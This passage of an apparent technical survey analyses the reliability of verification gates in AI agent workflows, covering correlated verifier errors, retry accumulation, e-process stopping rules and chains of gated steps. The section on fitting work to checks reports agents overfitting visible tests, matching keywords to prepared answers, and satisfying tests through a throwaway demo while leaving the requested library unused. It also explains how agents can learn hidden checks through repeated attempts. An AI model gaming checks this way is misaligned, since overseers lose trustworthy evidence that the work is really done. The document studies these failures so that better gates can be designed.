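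It is also best to take only one wrong answer from each task. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined nearly 25,000 mathematics problems with eight attempts at each, marked by the same rule-based program. The program's errors on attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, so eight attempts gave only as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was high for answers with square roots or intervals and near zero for answers with units. Part of the correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between problems.

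A deterministic check returns the same verdict every time, so running it twice gives a correlation of 1 and no information about other checks. The second verdict should then come from the check the operator is considering adding. The operator needs to know what share of the errors missed by the existing checks the new check also misses.

### Checks from a different source

In Han's first example, five gates of the same kind give 95.3%, and five more raise this to 98.2%. Suppose that the operator instead adds one check whose errors are unrelated to the others and which also accepts 30% of wrong answers. Reliability rises to 98.5%, so one different check does more than five similar ones. (Han's model assumes that all gates are alike, so the advice to mix them goes a little beyond the theory.)

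Using judges from several companies does not guarantee unrelated errors. Kohli found an average correlation of about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. *VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit from diversity, with a verifier from a different family adding about seven times as much as a repeat of the same model. But much of that work uses simulated errors, and the strongest statistical association in its table is between verifiers from different families, which is hard to reconcile with the claim.

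Weighting the models' votes recovers only part of the accuracy lost to shared errors. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) found shared errors within and across six families of models, and beat a majority vote on accuracy by giving less weight to models that depend on one another. In Kohli's tests, the stable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A method that directly used the correlations closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a plain vote on another. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a trained combination of nine verifier outputs reached 52.3%, compared with 59.3% for the best verifier alone.

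A more promising approach is to change the evidence that a check uses. Two judges that both read an agent's code can fall for the same plausible mistake, while a test that runs the code may expose it. A judge can also catch errors that fixed checks miss, as a language-model judge did with the placeholder that Afoud and Wu's fixed gates had passed. Different methods can still share errors if they have a common origin, for example when the tests and the judge's instructions come from the same misreading of the task.

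Running a judge several times still helps when its mistakes are mostly random, as the results on science questions suggest. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports leading results on coding, robotics and medical tasks with a system that combines repeated evaluation, finer scores and judgements split into separate criteria. The overall results therefore do not show how much the repetition contributes.

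## Retrying until the gate opens

Most of the error rates so far describe a gate's decision on one piece of work. But an agent usually tries again after a hold, and every attempt brings another chance of an error. If the agent can't do the task, everything it submits is wrong, so the gate can open only by error.

### How false accepts add up

A gate with false-accept rate α rejects m independent wrong attempts in a row with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. The probability that it accepts at least one of them is therefore

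1 − (1 − α)ᵐ.

With an α of 5%, this comes to 14% over three attempts, 23% over five and 40% over ten. If α stays at 5% and nobody limits the retries, the gate will eventually open.

To keep the total below 5% over ten attempts, α has to be about 0.5% on each. By the earlier formula for zero errors, showing that a gate meets this limit requires testing it on about 585 wrong results and having it reject them all. Designers can easily overlook the problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues point to a recent scheduling framework for agents that allows each step several retries. Its proven bound on the probability that every output is correct uses each check's error rate for a single attempt and does not include the number of retries.

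The formula applies when the agent submits new wrong work each time. A deterministic check gives the same verdict on identical work, so resubmitting it does no harm. But with a flaky check, rerunning it on unchanged work until it passes has the same effect as submitting new attempts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that this fills the accepted work with items "that passed by flake", and recommends recording every rerun so that anyone can see how many a pass required.

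Taking a majority of several runs is different from retrying until one passes, because the failures count too. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Repeating independent checks on one answer can make the verdict more reliable, but its theorem does not cover drawing new answers, which is a search.

### Easy tasks and impossible ones

Retrying does no harm to reliability if every attempt has the same chance p of being correct, whatever the task. Iyengar derives the probability of ending up with a correct answer after at most N attempts:

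r × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

Here s = pβ + (1 − p)α is the probability that the gate accepts an attempt, right or wrong, so the second factor is the chance that the gate opens within N attempts. The accepted-step reliability r doesn't depend on N. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* shows that the agent needs an average of 1/s attempts for each accepted step.

In the running example with local defects, the strict gate accepts 66% of steps on the first attempt and 96% within three, while r stays at 98.7%. Retrying recovers nearly all the false rejects without making accepted work less reliable.

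This result holds only if every failure is due to chance. If the agent instead always gets the same 20% of steps wrong, with a new local defect on each attempt, the strict gate's r falls to 97.1% with up to three attempts and 92.0% with up to ten.

The fall is steeper when there are more tasks the agent can't solve. Suppose each attempt has an 80% chance of success on half of an agent's tasks and no chance on the other half, and the gate has an α of 5% and a β of 95%. The table shows the results for 1,000 tasks.

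| Attempts allowed | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | r | r for results accepted on the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 30 | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 2 | 467 | 55 | 89.5% | 77.8% |
| 3 | 488 | 78 | 86.2% | 46.8% |
| 5 | 493 | 120 | 80.5% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 494 | 207 | 70.4% | almost 0% |

Most solvable tasks pass on the first or second attempt, so nearly all later attempts are at impossible tasks. The third attempt adds 20 correct results and 23 wrong ones. By the fifth, 95% of the results the gate newly accepts are wrong.

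The last column helps set the retry limit. If a false accept and a false reject are equally bad, the operator should allow two attempts. If a false accept is ten times as bad, even the second attempt isn't worthwhile, because it adds only 3.5 correct results for every wrong one.

Real tasks divide somewhat like this. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Retrying until an answer passes works with a perfect checker, but unit tests and model judges also pass wrong answers. By Iyengar's account, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), an early study of the subject, found that the best number of attempts is often small.

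Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured the decline on mathematics problems. They grouped the problems roughly by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted an answer, and human experts then reviewed a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% wrong where two attempts had been enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Two language-model judges found fewer errors but the same trend. (The human figures probably include solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which particularly concerns Rao and colleagues.)

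Their formulas also lead to a useful rule of thumb. If a gate never rejects correct work and a task passes one attempt in N, the share of its passes that are wrong is

(N − 1) × α / (1 − α).

With an α of 5%, false accepts make up 5% of passes for a task that passes every second attempt, 21% for one that passes one in five and 47% for one in ten. At one in 20, the share reaches 100%, because false accepts alone would produce that many passes. A single run gives only a rough idea of a task's pass rate, but a pass after a long series of failures deserves more suspicion than a pass on the first attempt.

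The number of attempts also affects how strict a gate should be. Iyengar tested a language-model verifier on patches for SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per problem, requiring a score of at least 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches and the agent could not try again. Iyengar's planning method therefore used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. Retries make false rejects less harmful and false accepts more common, so an operator who raises the retry limit should usually tighten the gate.

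### Fitting the work to the checks

So far α has been the same on every attempt. But the agent can usually see which checks failed, and it can use this information either to repair the work or just to get the work past those checks. If it does the latter, α rises from one attempt to the next.

Some wrong work passes even without feedback. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), 50 of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed model-written tests (21.8%) failed the hidden tests or the project's existing ones. The share was 33.0% for GPT-4o. Iyengar found across 17 models that the share of wrong programs that passed a benchmark's original tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

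With feedback, the gap between visible and hidden results can become very large. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build or modify other agents, which they could test on visible cases. The coding agents fitted their work to those cases in 14 of 25 optimisation runs and in 13 of the 33 editing runs that produced a result. One edited agent scored 100 on the visible cases and 28.3 on the hidden ones. In another case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched keywords in each task to prepared instructions for the visible categories, which gained 59.4 points on visible cases and lost 15.1 on hidden ones. In eight of ten editing runs by the same model, the finished agent violated a requirement on hidden cases even though the feedback had named that requirement.

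*Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026) suggests that a program that keeps growing as an agent revises it may fail on hidden cases, even if it passes the visible ones. The paper's agent infers a program from examples of inputs and outputs, revising the program as it sees more. Of the 42 final programs that failed on hidden cases, 36 had passed every example in the last visible set. These 36 averaged 834 characters, compared with 250 for the programs that succeeded, probably because the agent had added a patch for each awkward example. Of the 34 runs in which the program only grew from one revision to the next, 9 succeeded on the hidden cases.

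An agent can pass the tests without producing what the user requested. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents were asked to write a software library. Those with access to the tests put the tested behaviour directly into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. Withholding the tests didn't solve the problem, because agents then built the library but left it incomplete.

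A common precaution is to hide some of the checks from the agent. This helps mainly by preventing this kind of fitting. In the case in the table above, with ten attempts allowed, suppose there is a second check with the same error rates and independent errors. If the agent sees it and must pass both checks on the same attempt, r is 97.5%. If the operator hides it and runs it once on the work that the first check accepted, r is 97.8%, and the gate accepts fewer correct results. But if the agent learns to satisfy every check it can see, only the hidden one still has an α of 5%.

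Hidden checks become less informative with repeated use. If the gate names the check that failed, that check is no longer hidden on the next attempt. Even if the gate returns only "hold", the agent can keep changing its work until the check passes. A hidden check is therefore most informative when it runs once, at the end, and a failure goes to a person instead of back to the agent.

In *Proof-or-Stop*, Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) used hidden tests to measure how often a retry loop produces work that only appears finished. In their system, work advances to a state such as "tested" or "ready to merge" only with fresh evidence that a program can verify and that applies to the current version of the code, so a pass from before the latest edit doesn't count.

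The study ran each of several policies on 1,800 trials with an injected problem and counted how often the loop led to work that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. This happened 31 times (1.7%) with an ordinary loop on a limited computing budget and twice (0.1%) with the gated loop. The difference was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 2.5. It happened 14 times with a third policy, which used nearly as much computing as the gated loop and had a reviewer, but apparently did not require the reviewer's approval before advancing.

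Huang and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from enforcing the review, not just adding a reviewer. The difference between 14 and 2 supports the value of enforcement, but the drop from 31 to 14 suggests that an advisory reviewer also helps. The study used one family of models and only 24 tasks, so a few unusual tasks could account for much of the difference. It also doesn't show whether hidden checks improve a gate, because it used hidden tests only to measure the results.

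### Counting the failures too

A gate that opens at the first pass ignores the failures before it. Pitsane and Mogale's running confidence carries over between attempts, but it rises with each retry and never falls. A better rule would raise confidence after a pass and lower it after a failure, while still limiting the chance of an error over the whole series of attempts.

An e-process does this. It is a running measure of the evidence against some hypothesis, here "the agent can't do this task". Write Eₜ for its value after t attempts. It starts at E₀ = 1, it is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true,

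expected value of Eₜ, given everything seen so far ≤ Eₜ₋₁.

One can think of Eₜ as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis at fair odds or worse. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, however cleverly they choose their bets or the moment to stop. (The general definition is slightly wider than this one.)

Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, limits how often such a gambler gets rich by luck. If the hypothesis is true,

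P(Eₜ ≥ 1/δ at any time) ≤ δ.

Suppose the gambler stops on first reaching 1/δ, which happens with probability P. The expected final amount is at least P × 1/δ but can't exceed the initial 1, so P is at most δ. A gate that opens only when Eₜ reaches 20 will therefore open on at most 5% of impossible tasks, even with no limit on the number of attempts.

In the table's mixed case, an attempt at a solvable task passes the gate 77% of the time, and an attempt at an impossible task passes 5% of the time. A pass therefore multiplies E by 0.77/0.05 = 15.4, and a failure multiplies it by 0.23/0.95 = 0.24. For an impossible task, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 15.4 + 0.95 × 0.24 = 1, so E is an e-process.

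With a threshold of 20, one pass is not enough to open the gate, but two passes in a row raise E to 237 and open it. Two failures followed by a pass leave E at 0.9, slightly below its starting value, so the gate stays closed, although the ordinary rule would have opened it.

| Rule, up to ten attempts | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at the first pass | 494 | 207 | 70.4% |
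| Open when E reaches 20 | 491 | 11 | 97.9% |

The accumulating rule accepts almost as many correct results and avoids about 95% of the wrong ones. But the agent must attempt a task again even after a pass, so a solvable task takes 2.8 attempts on average instead of 1.3.

The rule needs an upper limit on the chance that wrong work passes, and the limit must hold on every attempt, whatever happened on earlier ones. This condition fails if the agent fits its work to the checks, or if a check misses a kind of error that the agent keeps making.

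### Scores compared with past failures

Operators often have only an evaluator's score, with no known error rates. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, propose a way to build an e-process from such scores when a model revises its answer repeatedly. Their hypothesis is that the task is infeasible, meaning that this combination of model and evaluator can't reliably solve it. The method has four steps:

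1. Before deployment, the operator runs the system on separate tasks, uses a stronger test to find the wrong answers, and keeps the scores of those that scored highest. These scores form a reference pool of n failures.
2. During deployment, a program ranks each new score against the pool. The result is a p-value, p = (1 + number of pool scores at least as high) / (n + 1). A small p means that few of even the best-scoring failures did as well.
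3. A fixed function turns p into a multiplier, which is larger for smaller p and averages at most 1 when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
4. The program multiplies E by this number and releases the answer once E reaches 1/δ. If that doesn't happen within a set number of attempts, it gives up. (Cho and Sun write α for δ.)

The pool contains only high-scoring failures because including very low scores would make a mediocre score look impressive. Cho and Sun tried several pools on a separate set of tasks. When the pool included every wrong answer, failures got small p-values too often, so Cho and Sun kept only the top-scoring 55%, which left 170 scores.

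They tested the method on MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python problems. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote ten programs in sequence for each problem. Each program's score was the share of 30 visible tests it passed, and 70 hidden tests determined whether it was correct. Of the 170 incorrect programs in the pool, 24 had passed all 30 visible tests, so even a perfect score has a p-value of 25/171, or 0.146. Each perfect score multiplies E by about 1.56, so with δ at 10% the method releases nothing until six programs in a row get perfect scores.

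Cho and Sun compared this with three simpler rules. One releases an answer when the model seems confident, one when the visible score is high and has stopped changing, and one as soon as a single p-value falls to δ or below. The model failed all ten attempts on 30 of the 178 test problems. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Rule | δ | Correct programs released | Wrong programs released | r | Releases on the 30 unsolved problems |
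|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | – | 102 | 37 | 73.4% | 23 |
| Stable score | – | 134 | 11 | 92.4% | 7 |
| Single p-value | 20% | 143 | 6 | 96.0% | 2 |
| Single p-value | 10% or 5% | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Accumulated evidence | 20% | 119 | 1 | 99.2% | 1 |
| Accumulated evidence | 10% | 114 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Accumulated evidence | 5% | 109 | 1 | 99.1% | 0 |

The single p-value rule releases nothing at 10% because no score can have a p-value below 0.146. Accumulation avoids this limit because several moderately good scores can add up to strong evidence, but it takes more attempts. At δ = 10%, it released programs for the solvable problems on the sixth attempt on average, while the single p-value rule at 20% usually released them on the first or second.

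Accumulation at 10% releases six fewer wrong programs than the single p-value rule at 20%, but also 29 fewer correct ones, so it is the better choice only if a false accept is at least about five times as bad as a false reject. The sample is also too small to confirm the 5% guarantee, because no releases on 30 unsolved problems is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%.

That guarantee has one assumption, which is that on an infeasible task, whatever has happened so far, the next score is no more likely to reach any given level than a score drawn at random from the pool. One test problem, deciding whether two lists follow the same pattern, violates this. The model's programs were wrong all ten times but always passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. Only about a fifth of the pool scored that high, so each attempt multiplied E by 1.185. After ten attempts E was 5.5, below the threshold of 10.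 Four more attempts would have taken it past 10, and the program would have released a wrong answer. At δ = 20% the threshold is 5, and this problem appears to be the one false release in the table.

Cho and Sun calculate how quickly small violations add up. If the distribution of p-values is off by at most ε on each attempt and no multiplier exceeds M, the error level over T attempts grows from δ to at most δ(1 + Mε)ᵀ. With M = 1.56, ε = 5% and ten attempts, a promised error level of 10% could rise to 21%. A task on which the evaluator makes the same mistake every time is a far larger violation, and a fixed limit on attempts is still the simplest protection against it.

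The share of released answers that are wrong can exceed the error level δ, because it also depends on how many tasks are infeasible. Suppose δ is 5%, the rule releases answers on 74% of feasible tasks, and all of those answers are correct. If half of all tasks are infeasible, up to 6% of released answers are wrong. If nine tenths are infeasible, up to 38% are wrong.

### Stopping runs that are going wrong

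*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mathematics for the opposite purpose. It tests the hypothesis that the agent's run will succeed, and stops the run when the evidence against success becomes strong enough. It therefore limits how often a run that would have succeeded is stopped, which for a gate is the false-reject rate, 1 − β. It does not limit α, the share of failing runs that continue to the end.

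After each step, a verifier scores the run so far. The program then computes a density ratio, which is how much more probable the whole sequence of scores is among failed runs than among successful ones. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so the researchers train a simple classifier on past runs to estimate the chance of success, g, from the scores. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is

(1 − g)/g × (share of successful runs)/(share of failed runs).

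If 60% of past runs succeeded and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success, the ratio is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 4 × 1.5 = 6. If the probabilities are exact, this ratio is an e-process, and no other e-process grows faster on average when a run is failing.

An estimated ratio may not be an e-process, so the threshold 1/δ no longer guarantees the false-alarm limit. Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from data. They record the highest ratio each run reached in a separate set of successful runs, then choose a threshold that few of them exceeded, with a margin for the sample size. This keeps false alarms within the limit for any score, even a poor one, as long as future runs resemble the past ones. With their settings, a limit of 10% requires at least 49 successful runs, and a limit of 5% requires at least 116. With fewer, the method never stops a run.

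The researchers tested it on six datasets of mathematics and general questions, with three agents. It kept false alarms within the chosen limit on all six. With a limit of 40% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, the results were:

| Method | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own score | 84% | 60% |
| Density ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 84% | 41% |
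| Density ratio with the calibrated threshold | 78% | 31% |
| Verifier's own score with the calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |

The calibrated threshold keeps both lower methods within the limit, and the density ratio makes it possible to catch many more failures. But if an operator used the third method as a gate, 22% of failing runs would get through. Passing would multiply the odds of success by only 0.69/0.22, or about 3. Sadhuka and colleagues mention in a footnote that swapping the two hypotheses would limit missed failures instead, which is what most gates need, but their experiments don't test that version.

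The savings from stopping early are modest. On the MATH dataset, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have done about as well. The best result, on another dataset, was 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

### When one failed check is final

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) also accumulates evidence but allows no recovery from a failure. In an interactive proof, an idea from computer science, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier by answering its questions. Here the prover is a language model defending a fixed claim, and the verifier is a person who checks one detail after another. Each passed check raises the evidence, and the person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ. The person rejects the claim for good if a single check fails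 or the rounds run out.

How much a pass counts depends on two probabilities. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the person carries it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), and a pass multiplies the evidence by the inverse of that bound. Zhang and colleagues prove that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers.

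In gambling terms, the person bets everything on each round. The evidence grows as fast as possible while the checks pass, but one failure reduces it to zero. In the mixed case, with α and δ both at 5%, such a rule would accept a task if the first attempt passed and reject it otherwise, which is the same as the single-attempt gate. The accumulating rule can recover from a failure, so it accepts 491 correct results per 1,000 tasks, compared with 380 for the single-attempt gate.

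Lengthening a review, like adding checks to a strict gate, lowers the chance of accepting both false and true claims. The probability that a true claim survives n rounds is at least the product of the rounds' success rates. A round succeeds when the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly. In one of the paper's examples, a false claim passes a properly executed check 20% of the time, the model always answers adequately, and the person's accuracy starts at 98.5% and drops by 0.1 percentage points each round.

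| Rounds | False claims accepted, at most | True claims rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| 11 | about 1 in 20 million | 19.9% |
| 12 | lower still | 22.0% |

If the operator will accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones, any length from 2 to 11 rounds meets both limits. For some tasks, no length meets both. For example, a person checking a conference timetable with 100 requirements might draw one at random in each round. If only one requirement is violated, a false claim passes a correctly executed check 99% of the time. With δ at 5% and a person who is right 90% of the time, a claim needs 332 passes in a row to be accepted, so hardly any true claim would be accepted under these assumptions.

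Unlike the other two methods, this one can take q from the structure of the task, as with random draws from a complete list, so the operator needs no sample of past failures. But q is harder to justify when the verifier is a language model. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues that did not use the formal evidence rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 and decided whether to accept its answers. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of correct initial answers without a change and 15% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of correct answers and 32% of wrong ones, so its approval slightly lowered the odds that an answer was correct. Accumulating such approvals would only make the operator more confident in wrong answers.

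The guarantee also covers only one claim. If the model revises its answer after a rejection, a new review begins, and Zhang and colleagues state that their theorems don't control the error over repeated cycles. Ten independent reviews of wrong answers, each with a 5% chance of error, would again let at least one through 40% of the time. An operator who expects up to ten reviews can set δ to 0.5% for each, which keeps the total chance of accepting a wrong answer at or below 5% even if the errors are related. In the example above, this raises the number of checks per review from two to four, and the maximum share of true claims rejected from 3.1% to 6.4%.

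## Guarantees over a chain of gated steps

An agent's task may take dozens of steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result, even if the steps a gate accepts are correct 98.7% of the time. Operators care mostly about the whole task, so they need to know how the error rates of single steps combine.

### The serial law

Suppose a task has n steps and succeeds only if every step is correct. Let rᵢ be the reliability of step i once its gate has accepted it, and R the reliability of the whole chain. Aksu proves that

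1 − Σ(1 − rᵢ) ≤ R ≤ the smallest rᵢ.

The upper bound holds because the chain can't succeed unless its least reliable step does. The lower bound holds because the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities. Neither bound depends on how the errors are related. If the errors are independent, R is the product r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

In the running example with local defects, the reliability of a task with 50 strict gates is between 37% and 98.7%, and the product of the step reliabilities is 53%. For the whole task to be 99% reliable, each step would need a reliability of 0.99^(1/50), or 99.98%, which is about one error in 5,000 accepted steps.

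Retrying cannot close this gap, because at best it leaves the reliability of accepted steps unchanged. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, study chains in which the agent retries each step until an attempt passes or the retries run out. They prove that no limit on retries can guarantee the target unless accepted steps meet the threshold above. (A system that can repair an error after accepting it may do better.)

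*GraphFlow* (2026) reports that an automated workflow succeeded in 97.08% of its attempts to create an order in a health-records system. If failures were independent, fifty such attempts would all succeed only 23% of the time, though shared outages, retries and human help would change that figure.

### Fifty gates in a row

False rejects accumulate too. A faultless worker passes one strict gate 81.7% of the time, so it would pass 50 such gates in a row, each on the first try, about once in 24,000 runs. The table compares several rules from earlier sections, assuming that defects are local and errors are independent.

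| Rule at each of 50 steps | Reliability per step | Reliability of the whole task | Faultless worker never held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 80% | 0.001% | 100% |
| One check may fail | 82.4% | 0.006% | 44% |
| Every check must pass | 98.7% | 53% | 0.004% |
| Majority of three runs per check | 99.8% | 91% | 55% |
| Majority of five runs per check | 99.97% | 98.6% | 96% |
| Majority of seven runs per check | 99.995% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

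Allowing one failure leaves about nine wrong steps among the 50 accepted ones. If the defects are spread instead, the chance that the whole task is correct is 98.5% with strict gates and 87% with tolerant ones, even though the two rules differ by only 0.3 percentage points on a single step.

With strict gates and up to five attempts per step, the faultless worker finishes 99% of its runs and needs 61 attempts on average. With up to eight attempts per step, the ordinary agent, which is right 80% of the time, also finishes 99% of its runs, but only 53% of the finished runs are correct. If one gate in a hundred is broken and rejects everything, 39% of 50-step tasks can never finish.

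The last three rows improve both figures because repeated runs correct errors in both directions. Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the total work required. A longer chain needs more precise gates, which require more checks at each step. If every check must pass, correct work passes less often as checks are added, and the total work grows as the chain's length raised to a power greater than one. With a majority rule, it grows only slightly faster than the length. Both results, like the last three rows of the table, assume that repeated checks err independently.

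### When one error leads to another

The product rule also holds for dependent errors, provided that each rᵢ is estimated only from runs in which all the earlier steps were correct. If the rates also count runs with earlier errors, their product can be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each succeeds half the time, so the product is 25%. But the task succeeds 50% of the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails.

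Agents' errors tend to cluster. In software, computer-use and science tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that one wrong step made the next roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Lin and colleagues measured clustering in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For both models they tested, multiplying average step accuracies underestimated how many runs were still error-free, except in the first few steps.

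Estimating a run's chance of success by multiplying the average accuracy of its steps can give a figure that is far too low. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of going wrong if all earlier steps are correct, and every step after the first error is also wrong. Then 61% of 50-step runs contain no error. But only 78% of all steps are correct, and raising that average to the 50th power gives an estimated success rate of one run in 200,000.

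An operator can avoid this problem by testing whole runs. By the earlier formula for zero errors, it takes 299 accepted runs without an error to show that at most 1% are wrong. Showing that at most 0.02% of accepted steps are wrong takes about 15,000 steps without an error. That is the same amount of work, and the operator would still have to work out how the step errors combine.

### Tolerated failures and changed states

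Even if no check passes a false property, a gate with tolerance c can still let through up to c false properties at each step. After 50 steps with c = 1, up to 50 of the 500 checked properties may be false, although no gate recorded more than one failure.

Later gates can prevent this by repeating the earlier checks and applying the tolerance to the whole list. In the running example, the last gate would run 500 checks and open only if at most one failed. Correct work produces about ten false failures in 500 checks, so the gate would open for correct work only about once in 2,200 tries. A list that long needs much more reliable checks, and it should leave out properties that are meant to change, such as "the email is still a draft".

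An accepted error also changes the state that later checks rely on. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a small mistake, such as a missing filter in a database query, stays in the agent's working files, where later steps use it as if it were correct. The output can then be consistent but wrong. For instance, a check that a report's total matches its table passes if both wrongly include the same customers. The α and β that an operator measured on steps that started from a correct state no longer apply.

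A later gate may also correctly reject every attempt because an earlier step is at fault, and then retrying the current step is useless. Bhardwaj and colleagues let a failed step reopen one that has already finished. Each repair restores the retries of the steps it reopens, so if every step had its own repair allowance, two steps could reopen each other forever. They prove that the process always ends if, among other conditions, all steps share one limit on repairs. With R repairs allowed, the maximum number of attempts is R + 1 times what it would be without repairs. Fifty steps with five attempts each and three repairs therefore take at most 1,000 attempts.

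### Dividing an error budget

The lower bound in the serial law can be used to set an error budget for the chain. If the step error rates add up to at most δ, the chance of at least one error in the chain is at most δ, regardless of how the errors depend on one another.

The simplest way to divide δ is equally among the steps, so with 50 steps and a δ of 1%, each gets 0.02%. But some steps are much easier to check than others. If 45 steps have precise checks and need only 0.002% each, the other five can have 0.18% each, nine times the equal share.

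*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an unequal division of the error budget on a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and passes a question to a stronger model when its confidence is low. The paper distinguishes a stage's error rate from its contribution to the total error. A stage that accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong has an error rate of 20% but adds only 2 percentage points to the total. Dividing the budget according to cost gave 10.6% to 46.7% more accuracy per unit of cost than equal shares, but the budget was very loose, allowing wrong accepted answers on 45% of questions. Only one stage of a cascade answers each question, so the contributions add up exactly to the total error, whereas in a chain of steps their sum is only an upper limit.

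A budget can also reflect how much harm an error would do. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate threshold and risk budget for each kind of field in a tool call. An operator could then allow less risk for a payment's recipient than for its description.

If an operator uses strict gates only at irreversible steps and tolerates a failure everywhere else, each strict gate has to check everything the action depends on, including work that earlier gates let through. In the running example with local defects, only about 5% of runs that reach the first irreversible step after 15 tolerant gates are free of mistakes. A strict gate that examines only the payment would approve a correctly executed payment of a wrong invoice.

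A final check on the whole result is useful after good step gates, but it is a poor substitute for them. It is one more gate, so the odds formula applies. With an α of 5% and a β of 95%, a final check after 50 strict gates raises the reliability of the task from 53% to 96%, and the agent needs about two full runs for each accepted result. After 50 tolerant gates, the same check raises reliability from 0.006% to only about 0.1%.

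### A million steps by voting

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that completed a chain of more than a million steps without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models that had to produce the whole solution themselves rarely got past six disks.

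MAKER uses separate model calls for each move. Each call receives the current position, the previous move and a written strategy, and returns the next move and the new position. There are no outside checks of whether a move is correct. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other. If each vote is correct with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree (the worst case), the winning answer is correct with probability

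1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The odds that it is correct are therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, so each extra vote in the lead multiplies them by the same factor. For a chain of n steps to succeed with probability t, the lead must be at least

k = ln(t^(−1/n) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up.

The table gives the lead needed for a 95% chance of completing the chain without an error.

| Votes that are correct | 50 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
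|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 99% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so long chains cost little more per step than short ones.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that made roughly one mistake in a thousand moves, and required a winning move to lead by three votes. They discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because about a tenth of very long answers were wrong. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, although one took 18 rounds of voting.

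This success depends on features that many agent tasks lack. Each call produced only one move. If a call had to produce several, votes would agree only if their whole sequences matched, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call. The answers were also easy to compare, whereas two correct programs rarely match word for word. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Its mistakes were also nearly independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times.

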